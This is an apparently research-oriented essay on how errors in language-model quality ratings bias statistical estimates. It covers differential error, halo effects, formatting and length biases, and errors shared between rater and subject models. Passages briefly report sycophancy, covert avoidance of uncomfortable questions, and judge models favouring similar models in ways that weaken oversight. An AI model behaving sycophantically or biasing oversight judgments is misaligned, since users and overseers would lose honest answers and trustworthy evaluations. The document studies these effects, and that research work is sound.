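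Reporting effect sizes instead of significance tests doesn't avoid the problem. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true partial correlation was 0.01, but the average estimate from samples of 100 was 0.22, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40. They found a similar pattern in real data from 604 adults who answered two personality questionnaires that both measure extraversion. They tested whether each extraversion score predicted 60 kinds of behaviour after controlling for the other. In ordinary regressions, both scores often seemed to. When the analysis allowed for measurement error, they almost never did.

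Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no choices, has the same problem. When Brunner and Austin used it with the noisy control from their sign-reversal example, a non-existent effect appeared in 957 of 1,000 datasets of 250 observations. With a two-category control that misclassified 40% of cases, the false effect appeared in 995 of 1,000 datasets. It still appeared in 919 when they discarded observations until every combination of treatment and recorded category was equally common, because balancing the conditions on a noisy label doesn't balance them on the true category.

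### Results for machine-generated variables

These results predate language models, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what produced the rating. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, analyse the common practice of generating a variable with an algorithm and then using it in a regression as if it were ordinary data. They prove that if the algorithm's error rate stays the same as the sample grows, the estimates converge on the wrong values, including the coefficients on any other variables that correlate with the generated one. Authorship is one of those variables when the analysis controls for a quality rating.

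If an algorithm improves as the dataset grows, so that its errors shrink in step with sampling error, the usual confidence interval has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. Widening the interval a little doesn't correct this bias, though economists had mostly worried that their standard errors were too small. For yes-or-no labels, the size of the problem depends on the share of false positives in the data times the square root of the sample size. A researcher who collects four times as much data therefore has to halve that share to keep the problem from growing.

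In a simulation with 25,000 observations, the algorithm gave the wrong label in 1.2% of cases, which lowered the estimated effect of the labelled property by only about 2%. But the 95% confidence intervals were so narrow that they contained the true value only about 5% of the time. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, also warn that ignoring labelling errors causes substantial bias even when accuracy is above 90%.

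Battaglia and colleagues found large distortions in real data too. They used 1,268,651 American job advertisements that a language model had labelled by whether they offered remote work. The model had agreed with human labels on 98% of 4,050 test advertisements. Within occupations, the average size of the estimated link between remote work and log pay was 0.226 before correction for labelling errors and 0.337 after. Only 17.3% of the uncorrected estimates fell inside the corrected confidence intervals.

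In a second application, an algorithm summarised the working style of 916 chief executives from their time diaries. When Battaglia and colleagues used only a tenth of each diary, the estimated link between style and company sales fell from 0.40 to 0.21, and the coefficient on company size rose from 1.21 to 1.24. Executives of larger companies tended to score higher on the style measure, so when that measure is noisier, the coefficient on company size should absorb part of the link between style and sales. The rise is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of this by itself.

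Yes-or-no labels don't have classical error, because a true "yes" can only be mislabeled as "no". The formula *gd*(1 − *r*) is therefore exact for graded scores but only approximate for labels.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the error

In principle, a researcher can remove random error by setting the language model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated ratings of the same text should be identical.

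In practice, ratings at temperature zero are nearly identical from run to run. Earlier studies reviewed in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, compared with as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining variation comes from how servers batch requests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 answers were the same.

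Even if the rater model gave each text the same score on every run, *r* would not equal 1, because the error *u* in the formula would still vary from text to text. Suppose the model scores one proposal a point too low because its dry humour reads as careless, and another too high because it contains a fashionable phrase. At temperature zero, it makes both errors every time. If such errors are unrelated to authorship and quality, they are classical error and flatten the slope just as run-to-run noise would. *When Predictions Become Regressors* separates the error in a machine-generated variable into model error, which comes from a wrong rule for turning texts into scores, and measurement noise. Lowering the temperature reduces only the measurement noise.

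*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) provides a small test of the difference between repeatability and accuracy. A judge model scored 30 pairs of prompts and answers for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers knew the intended level of each pair, and the judge scored each one five times at three temperatures. The typical spread between repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average score and the intended level stayed at about 0.88. The scores became less repeatable while their average remained about as accurate, although the pairs were easy to order because the ten at each level were far apart from those at the others.

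A low temperature doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings track any agreed standard of quality, and how well they do so can vary by task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had language models mark physics essays, scientific plots and model-written answers to exam questions, all at temperature zero. The models ranked the exam answers and plots much as human markers did, with correlations above 0.6 for the answers and above 0.83 for the plots. For the essays, the correlation was close to zero. The human markers barely agreed with each other about the essays either, so this result doesn't show that the models were wrong.

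### What averaging removes

Averaging several calls reduces only the part of the error that changes from call to call. In the worked example, suppose the error variance of 0.5 consists of 0.4 from fixed misreadings and 0.1 from chance. Averaging *k* calls for each proposal gives an error variance of 0.4 + 0.1/*k*. Ten calls raise *r* from 0.67 to 0.71 and lower the spurious effect from 0.167 to 0.145. More calls cannot lower the spurious effect below 0.143.

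Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much of the error repeats across calls. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times for each answer. Zhang and Martinez analysed correct and incorrect answers separately, so consistent differences in a model's verdicts between answers in the same group reflected error. On the more balanced of their two sets of questions, repeated verdicts on the same answer had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. In the most favourable case, they estimate that 20 calls would be worth 1.89, and that no number of calls would be worth 2.

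Sunkavalli's audit shows how far repeatability can exceed reliability. The 12 models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. For essays on the same topic, the variance of a single model's scores had three parts:

- 13,716 from differences between essays that the models had in common,
- 3,471 from each model's lasting disagreements with the others about particular essays,
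- 1,877 from changes between calls.

The first two parts repeat from call to call, so the repeatability of a single score is 0.90. But a model's lasting disagreements with the others are probably mostly error. If only the common part reflects quality, *r* is 0.72 for one call and 0.80 for an unlimited number. Using 0.90 in the formula would then understate the spurious effect for a single call in the worked example, giving 0.05 instead of 0.14.

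Even 0.72 is probably too high, because the common part includes any mistakes that all 12 models made. The models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, though errors in the human scores explain some of the shortfall. Sunkavalli concludes that averaging makes a score stable but "sharpens a biased number".

A rating at temperature zero can be less informative than an average of calls at a higher temperature. Suppose the rater model has a 60% chance of scoring a proposal 70 and a 40% chance of scoring it 80. Many calls at temperature 1 would average 74. At temperature zero the score is always 70, the same as for a proposal that the model would rate 70 every time at temperature 1. *GYROval* cites a warning from the researcher Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may turn variation between runs into fixed differences between items, which more calls cannot average away.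 In his example of true-or-false answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero tripled the variance of the estimate.

### Coarse and bunched scores

Rounding also produces the same error every time. Suppose the rater model in the worked example makes no mistakes but can only answer "good" or "bad", with the dividing line halfway between the average human-written and the average model-written proposal. Controlling for this label leaves a spurious effect of 0.18, slightly more than controlling for the noisy but graded rating does, because model-written proposals are still better on average than human-written ones within each label. Arena's five tone labels have the same limitation, although five categories lose less information than two.

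Brunner and Austin report that splitting a control into fewer categories causes more false positives, with two categories worse than three and three worse than four. Even replacing exact values with their ranks, which contained no random error, produced a false effect in 544 of 1,000 simulated datasets.

A scale from 0 to 100 doesn't prevent this if the rater model uses only a few of the numbers, as Nadaf's alignment judge did. Instructions meant to improve the scores can also make them bunch together. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models example essays with their marks, the models' marks moved towards the human average and became less spread out than the human marks. The average of the models' marks then had the smallest error of any method they tried on the essays, but its correlation with the human ranking was only 0.03. Reporting only the average error would have made this look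 like an improvement.

Compressing the ratings leaves more confounding behind only when the errors don't shrink in proportion. If the rater model halves both the differences in quality and the errors, the slope doubles and the adjustment stays the same. In the worked example, halving the differences while the error variance stays at 0.5 lowers *r* from 2/3 to 1/3 and doubles the spurious effect to 0.333.

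A uniformly harsh rater is harmless too, because subtracting the same amount from every proposal's rating changes neither the slope nor the gap between the groups. The harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's models differed by 219 points on average, which would matter a great deal to a student who needed 600 to pass. Even an offset that large cancels when comparing the groups, but only if it is the same for human-written and model-written proposals.

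## Rating errors that differ between experimental conditions

An offset that applies to only one group doesn't cancel. Suppose the rater model in the worked example overrates polished prose. If model-written proposals are more polished than human-written ones, their quality ratings will be too high on average. This is differential error, or rating error whose average differs between experimental conditions.

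### Adding the rater's bias to the formula

The rating equation needs one more term:

*W* = *Q* + *kT* + *u*

As before, *T* is authorship and *u* is random error. *k* is the amount by which the rater model over-scores model-written proposals relative to human-written ones, and it is negative if the rater under-scores them.

The slope of favour on the rating is still *gr*, because the offset is the same for every proposal in a group. But the gap in average rating is now *d* + *k*:

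adjusted effect = (*b* + *gd*) − *gr*(*d* + *k*) = *b* + *gd*(1 − *r*) − *grk*

The term *gd*(1 − *r*) is the confounding that remains because of random error. The new term, −*grk*, has the opposite sign to *k* as long as better proposals get more favour. Over-scoring model-written proposals therefore makes the subject model appear less favourable to machine authorship than it is, as in the earlier example with an error of 0.2. Under-scoring them has the opposite effect.

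In the worked example, *b* = 0, *g* = 0.5, *d* = 1 and *r* = 2/3:

| Over-scoring of model-written proposals (*k*) | Measured quality gap | Estimated effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.167 |

At *k* = −0.5 the bias is double what random error alone would cause. At *k* = 0.5 the two errors cancel exactly, and the researcher gets the right answer by luck. The errors can also hide a real effect. If the subject model did favour machine authorship by 0.1, a *k* of 0.8 would bring the estimate to zero. A null result is therefore not evidence that the rating was good.

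Reducing only one of the errors can make the estimate worse. Averaging ten calls, which raised *r* from 0.67 to 0.71 in the earlier example, does not change *k*. With *k* = 0.5, this averaging moves the estimate from 0 to −0.03, and removing all random error would move it to −0.25.

*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) shows that when measurement error is nondifferential, adjusting for a badly measured confounder still leaves less bias than not adjusting in many realistic settings. Analysts can't rely on this result when the error is differential. In the worked example, the unadjusted estimate is 0.5, and adjusting moves it further from the truth if *k* is below −1 or above 2. A *k* below −1 would mean that the rater scores the human proposals higher on average even though the model's are better, which is quite possible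 if the rater is biased against machine prose.

### High accuracy does not rule it out

A rater's agreement rate with human labels reflects how many errors it makes, but the bias depends on where they fall.

A hypothetical experiment uses 1,000 human-written and 1,000 model-written proposals, with 500 good and 500 bad in each group. The subject model gives every good proposal a favour score of 1 and every bad one 0, so authorship has no effect, and there is no confounding to remove. The rater model labels 100 bad model-written proposals as good and all the others correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 95%.

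Among the proposals labelled good, the human-written ones average 1 and the model-written ones average 500/600, or 0.83. The regression combines this gap with the proposals labelled bad, where there is no gap, and estimates a bias of 0.09 against machine authorship. A comparison that ignored quality would have given the correct answer, zero. A control with the same 95% accuracy would also have given zero if its errors had been spread evenly, with 25 in each direction in each group, and so would a control with 80% accuracy and evenly spread errors.

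Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patient records, where the label was the outcome. A drug raised the log-odds of an adverse reaction by 1.0, and three imaginary annotators recorded who had reacted:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
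| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators have almost the same accuracy and produce larger errors than the sloppy one, in opposite directions.

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, where human markers' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. Random error could explain some of the shortfall, since noise widens the spread of scores and so shrinks a standardised effect. If that were the whole explanation, the models that agreed best with the human markers should have given the largest effects, but the model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a fairly modest estimate, and the largest came from one with a correlation of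 0.65.

The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human labels gave a difference of 0.24 in favour of credit, but labels from two of the eight models reversed it. Random mislabelling would shrink the difference towards zero but not reverse it, so these models' errors must have differed between good and bad news.

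Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had found the same thing with the models of the time. They used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts discussed their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. ChatGPT's codes matched the sociologists' 90.9% of the time, but for many of the 19 codes its errors were related to traits of the speaker, such as refugee status, sex or education. In the sociologists' coding, refugees voiced low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's coding, refugees voiced them less often, though the difference was not significant. Small classifiers that the researchers trained on the hand-coded interviews made errors related to the speaker's traits for only one code.

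In all these cases the machine label was the outcome. When the label is a covariate instead, the formula multiplies *k* by −*gr*, which is −1/3 in the worked example, so the same rater would cause a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The numbers don't carry over to covariates, but it still holds that *k* is often not zero and that two raters with similar accuracy can have very different values of it.

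### A judge that counted reports of errors as errors

The question given to a rater model can cause differential error even if the model answers it well. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, retracts an earlier finding for this reason. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge model compared the agents' outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged each one that an output contradicted. The flagged share rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them, and Rodrigues had concluded from this that the false information was contaminating the team.

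But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" also gets a flag, although it has just caught the mistake. Agents that read each other's messages have more mistakes to report, so the judge's error grows with the treatment. Rodrigues had three models from three companies label the same outputs again, this time separating wrong values that an output asserted from those it attributed to someone else:

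| What the score counts | No messages | Full exchange | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incompatible statement (original judge) | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Any incompatible statement (new judges) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Only wrong values the output asserts (new judges) | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last difference runs from −0.046 to +0.004. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the wrong destination, none asserted it and 49 attributed it to another agent or source. When Rodrigues counted the new judges' labels in the original way, most of the original increase reappeared, so asking a more capable judge the same question would not have helped.

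The corrected result is less certain than the existence of the error, because nobody has yet checked the labels against human labels and the full-exchange condition had only ten trials. In 40 new trials per condition with Claude models as judges, full exchange changed the asserted rate by −0.051 when two judges had to agree and by +0.016 when either one was enough. In another test, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents and 16 trials per condition, the asserted rate fell from 0.156 to 0.018 while the count of all incompatible statements rose from 0.345 to 0.573, so the original scoring method would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

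The judge's scores are outcomes here too, but they could also serve as a control. Suppose a subject model chooses between plans from the two kinds of team, and a researcher uses the judge's flags to hold accuracy fixed. The judge under-scores the accuracy of teams that exchange messages, so *k* is negative, and the analysis will overstate how much the subject model favors their plans for reasons other than accuracy.

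### Scores that shift with language or model version

Measuring *k* directly requires texts that differ in the treatment but not in quality, and translations come close. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight evaluators score instructions and answers in English and in professional translations into 22 languages. Four evaluators were general language models that rated answers from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which are trained to score how good an answer is.

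The language models' average ratings of the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher, and for the reward models the rank correlation between amount of web text and score was −0.81. Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. An experiment that compares how a subject model treats Hindi and English texts and controls for rated quality would therefore have a positive *k* for Hindi.

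The usual check on such evaluators tests whether they prefer the better of two answers in the same language. It doesn't detect a shift in scores between languages, because a shift that applies to both answers cancels. One reward model preferred the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with a single cut-off for both languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones scored high enough to pass. Subtracting a fixed amount for each language narrowed such gaps by 61% on average. Some of the gap remained partly because the shift also varied from one answer to the next.

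When the content is not the same in every language, a researcher can measure only the sum *d* + *k*. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, studied 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A sentiment classifier scored 36.5% of the English answers as negative but only 0.7% of the others. The chatbots may have been more critical in English, or the classifier may have been better at detecting criticism in English, the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training data. Żatuchin concludes that the data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Someone who used the scores as a control would be right to subtract the whole gap if it came from the chatbots, but would introduce an error by subtracting any of it if it came from the classifier.

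A change of rater halfway through a study can have the same effect. When Sunkavalli had successive versions of the same models mark the same essays, every update shifted the average score. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points out of 1,000, or about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, while the correlation with those scores hardly changed (0.51 and 0.53). A researcher who rated the human-written proposals before such an update and the model-written ones after it would get a large negative *k* even if *k* would otherwise be zero. Researchers can easily avoid this by rating all the texts with one version and in mixed order.

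### Halo effects

People who form a good overall impression of something tend to rate its separate qualities too highly. Psychologists have called this the halo effect since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) sets out a test for it in which a language model is told that one attribute of an asset is good or bad and must then evaluate an unrelated attribute.

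A halo effect becomes differential error when the irrelevant property differs between conditions. Suppose the rater model adds *h* points to a proposal's quality rating for each unit of warmth in its tone, and model-written proposals are warmer by *s* units. Then *k* = *hs*. With *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, *k* is 0.5, even though the rater treats equally warm human and model-written proposals the same way and may have no information about who wrote them. Bias toward text from the rater's own model family could also contribute to *k*, but *k* can be large without it.

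Camuffo and colleagues found a halo effect from fame. They asked a model to assess business models and added a line saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the idea. The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

Formatting has a similar effect on many raters. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models chose the markdown version more often than the plain one, by 68 to 76 percentage points. The gap was 40 points for Llama 3.3 and 10 for GPT-4o. Markdown might really be easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while all the models except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

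Even the direction of the length bias depended on the rater. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and the Gemini models tended to prefer the padded one, GPT-4o was about neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one. If model-written proposals are wordier than human ones, *k* could be positive with one rater and negative with another. The raters were choosing between two answers, so their choices show the likely direction of an error in a quality score but not its size.

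Sentiment raters can confuse tone with topic in the same way. A calm, kind answer about a funeral contains many sad words, which is presumably why Arena told Gemini to ignore how gloomy the subject was. The classifier in Żatuchin's study wasn't told which brand to assess, so it could score an answer as negative because of a remark about a competitor. Error rates also vary by topic. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025), a study of South African languages, GPT-4 misclassified between 6.5% and 10.9% of texts, depending on the government-related topic. Those rates are a reason to check for differential error, but they don't measure it because they don't show the direction of the errors.

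### Whether a better prompt fixes it

The researcher can tell the rater model what to ignore, which works well when the problem is a badly chosen question. In Rodrigues's study, separating assertions from reports reduced an apparent increase of 0.20 to nearly zero, with the same judges and outputs.

It also helps to ask about one property at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments in its main tests for this reason. Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score five aspects of an essay, either in a single call or in separate ones. With separate calls, the median correlation between aspects, after accounting for real differences in ability, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. (He found no good evidence that models are more prone to this halo effect than trained human markers.) A researcher who wants both a quality and a sentiment rating should ask for them separately.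 But the model still sees the text's tone when it rates quality, so separate calls can't remove a halo that comes from the text itself.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested explicit warnings. In one test, three models chose between a correct, plain answer and an incorrect one that the researchers had decorated with invented citations and scholarly jargon. The models did this with an ordinary prompt, with a prompt that described the bias in advance, and with a second step in which they criticised their own first verdict:

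| Judge model | Correct, ordinary prompt | Correct, with warning | Correct, with self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning helped a lot, but the decoration still misled the models in 9 to 25% of cases. Warnings did little for the properties that matter most in a quality rating. A warning about emotional tone raised accuracy by 4.4 points for Claude and 2.3 for Gemma, and had no effect on gpt-oss. Warnings about length raised or lowered accuracy by about a point, and warnings about formatting slightly lowered it for all three models. Self-criticism was more dependable. It improved accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, usually by a few points.

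The tests for citations, confident wording and formatting also can't detect a bias against these features, because the decorated answer was always the wrong one. A judge that had learned to mark down answers with citations would get a perfect score on the citation test, but in an experiment its *k* would be negative instead of positive. A fair test would need some pairs where the decorated answer is right. The questions also all had correct answers, and Yin and colleagues say that their results may not extend to more subjective judgments, which include most ratings of quality or tone.

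Ashwin and colleagues wrote prompts that defined each code in detail and gave four worked examples with reasons, but ChatGPT's errors still depended on who was speaking. Newer models probably follow such instructions better. But a warning about a bias can remove it, leave it unchanged or overcorrect it, so the researcher can't know how the warning affected *k* without checking the ratings on texts from both conditions.

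## When the rater and the subject model make the same errors

In the worked example so far, the subject model responds only to true quality and shares none of the rater model's errors. But both are language models, probably trained on much of the same text. If a fashionable phrase leads the rater to score a proposal too highly, it may also lead the subject model to favour that proposal. The rating then predicts the subject model's preference partly because both models make the same mistake.

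### Shared and private error

The rating error now has two parts:

*W* = *Q* + *c* + *u*

The shared error, *c*, is a departure from true quality that also affects the subject model. The private error, *u*, belongs to the rater alone. The subject's favour depends on quality and on the shared error:

*Y* = *bT* + *gQ* + *hc* + noise

Here *h* is the extra favour that the subject gives for each unit of shared error. Suppose for now that *c* averages zero in both groups and is unrelated to quality. The raw gap in favour is still *b* + *gd*, and the gap in average rating is still *d*. Only the slope of favour on the rating changes, because within each group the two now move together for two reasons:

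*m* = (*g* × variance of *Q* + *h* × variance of *c*) / (variance of *Q* + variance of *c* + variance of *u*)

adjusted effect = (*b* + *gd*) − *md* = *b* + *d*(*g* − *m*)

All the variances are within a condition. With *h* = 0 this is the earlier formula for random error. In the worked example, the error variance of 0.5 might consist of 0.25 shared and 0.25 private:

| Weight of the shared error in the subject's favour (*h*) | Slope on the rating (*m*) | Spurious effect of authorship |
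|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.583 | −0.083 |

When the subject responds to the same errors the rater makes, the slope that random error had flattened becomes steeper. At *h* = 0.5, the subject gives a point of shared error the same weight as a point of real quality. The rating then measures what the subject responds to better than it measures quality, and the bias halves. At *h* = 1.5, the subject gives the fashionable phrase three times as much weight as real quality. The slope exceeds *g*, so the regression subtracts too much and the subject appears biased against machine authors. If the subject responds negatively to what the rater overrates, *h* is negative and more confounding remains than with random error alone.

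The conditional reliability is 2/3 in every row, so the researcher can't identify which row applies even from a correct reliability figure. The slope doesn't help either, because the researcher doesn't know *g*.

### Equal quality or equal perceived quality

A shared error may also differ between the groups. Suppose both models overrate machine prose, which adds 0.5 to *c* for every model-written proposal, and *h* = 0.5. Of two equally good proposals, the subject then favours the model-written one by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the raw gap in favour to 0.75.

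A researcher who could control for true quality would subtract 0.5 and find an effect of 0.25. Suppose the researcher instead uses a rater with exactly the subject's taste and no private error. The rating gap is 1.5 and the slope is 0.5, so the regression subtracts 0.75 and the estimated effect is zero.

Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. The 0.25 is the subject's preference for machine prose at equal quality, which matters to an applicant who writes unaided and loses to a proposal no better than their own. The zero is its preference at equal *perceived* quality, which matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the subject rewards machine authorship for some reason other than finding the text better. Perceived quality is a mediator here, so controlling for it removes the bias that hurts the applicant.

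A real rater with the same taste would also have some private error. If that error had a variance of 0.25, the estimate would be 0.125, which isn't the correct answer to either question.

Laurito and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people which product descriptions were better. If they had controlled for GPT-4's own quality ratings instead, GPT-4's preference for its own descriptions might have largely disappeared from the results, even though people mostly preferred the human-written ones.

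### Twenty models as both subjects and raters

Wang and colleagues faced this choice in their study of task preferences. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. In one experiment, they gave a model two questions, mostly from Quora, and it had to pick the one it preferred and then answer it. They randomised the order of the questions and fitted a Bradley–Terry regression (the method behind the Arena ranking) with a term for position.

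To find out which properties of a question attracted or repelled the models, all 20 models labeled 514 questions on 15 features. These included writing quality, from poor to excellent; emotional tone, which could be neutral, curious, distressed or seeking validation; and "uncomfortable truth", which was how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. The regression estimated the effect of each feature with the other 14 held fixed, so each label also served as a control when estimating the effects of the others.

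In the main results, each model's regression used that model's own labels. Effects are in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Averaged over models, explicit obscenity lowered a question's score by 463 points, and a high level of uncomfortable truth lowered it by 310. A model would pick a question with a high level of uncomfortable truth over an otherwise identical one with a low level about 14% of the time. A high potential for a helpful answer raised the score by 204 points. The models also preferred well-written questions and ones with a distressed tone.

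The 20 models often disagreed about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, was 0.57 over all features. It was 0.82 for obscenity but 0.46 for writing quality and 0.39 for emotional tone. Two models gave a question the same quality label 59% of the time.

An appendix therefore repeats the analysis with consensus labels, giving each question the label that most of the 20 models chose. Models still generally preferred helpful, well-written and sophisticated questions and avoided obscene, risky and uncomfortable ones. But across 660 estimates, one for each model and feature level, the own-label and consensus-label results had a correlation of only 0.64, even though both analyses used the same choices. The average preferences look fairly robust, but the estimate for a particular model and feature can depend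 heavily on which labels are used.

### Why the two sets of labels differ

The results differed most for explicit questions and those high in uncomfortable truth. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case because a model avoids questions it considers uncomfortable, even if other models would label them differently. This reading is reasonable and fits a claim about how models respond to what they perceive.

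The same pattern could arise without any special sensitivity to discomfort. A model may be reluctant to answer a question for some other reason, such as the topic, and that reluctance may affect its choice and also lead it to pick a more negative label. The labelling prompt makes this halo effect more likely, because it asked for all 15 features in a single response.

Models also differ in how much discomfort a question needs before they label it "high". Suppose that 80 of 100 questions carry no discomfort, ten score 4 on a ten-point scale and ten score 10. Two models have the same aversion, 30 Elo points for each point of discomfort. The first labels every question scoring 4 or more "high". Its "high" questions average 7 and the rest average 0, so its estimated aversion is roughly 210 Elo points. The second labels only the tens "high". Its other questions average 0.44, so its estimated aversion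 is roughly 287. With consensus labels, the two models would get the same estimate.

Obscenity had among the highest agreement of any feature, yet its estimated effects were among those that changed most between the two sets of labels. Models labelled 94% of questions free of obscenity, and those are easy to agree on. The estimate for explicit questions depends on the few that remain, so relabelling a handful of them can shift it. Overall agreement therefore does not reliably show whether changing the rater would change the result.

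### Which labels suit which claim

A model's own labels are suitable for testing a claim about its motives. The study found that models avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which it calls "covert sycophancy." If this means that a model expects an unwelcome answer and steers away from it, the labels should reflect what that model expects, even if it is mistaken.

A claim about users requires a measure from outside the model. To test whether people with uncomfortable questions get less help, researchers need to know which answers would really be unwelcome, and a model can misjudge this. Comparisons between models also require a common set of labels. Otherwise a difference in labelling can look like a difference in preference, as in the example of the two thresholds.

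A label used only as a control can absorb part of the effect under study. Suppose a researcher estimates a model's aversion to uncomfortable truths while controlling for writing quality. If the model gives lower writing-quality ratings to questions about such truths, its ratings already contain some of the aversion, and controlling for them makes the aversion look smaller. Consensus labels help if this bias is peculiar to that model, but not if all 20 models share it.

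The correlation of 0.64 therefore shows only how sensitive the results are to labelling habits that vary between models, because habits that all 20 models share appear in both sets of labels. How serious this limitation is depends on how much error language models share.

### How much error models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly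 stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The task in their third dataset is closer to rating quality. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

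That figure probably overestimates shared error, because the human ratings contain error too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the raters share. If a person rates a résumé too low, every accurate model appears to have rated it too high. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, two models whose real errors are unrelated would appear to have errors with a correlation of 0.5.

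Shared errors also affect how models judge one another's work. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judge models decided whether other models' answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes on a multiple-choice version of the test resembled their own. After adjustment for the answering model's true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. A rater may therefore score one condition too high because the model that wrote its texts makes similar mistakes. This bias is separate from a rater's preference for its own model family.

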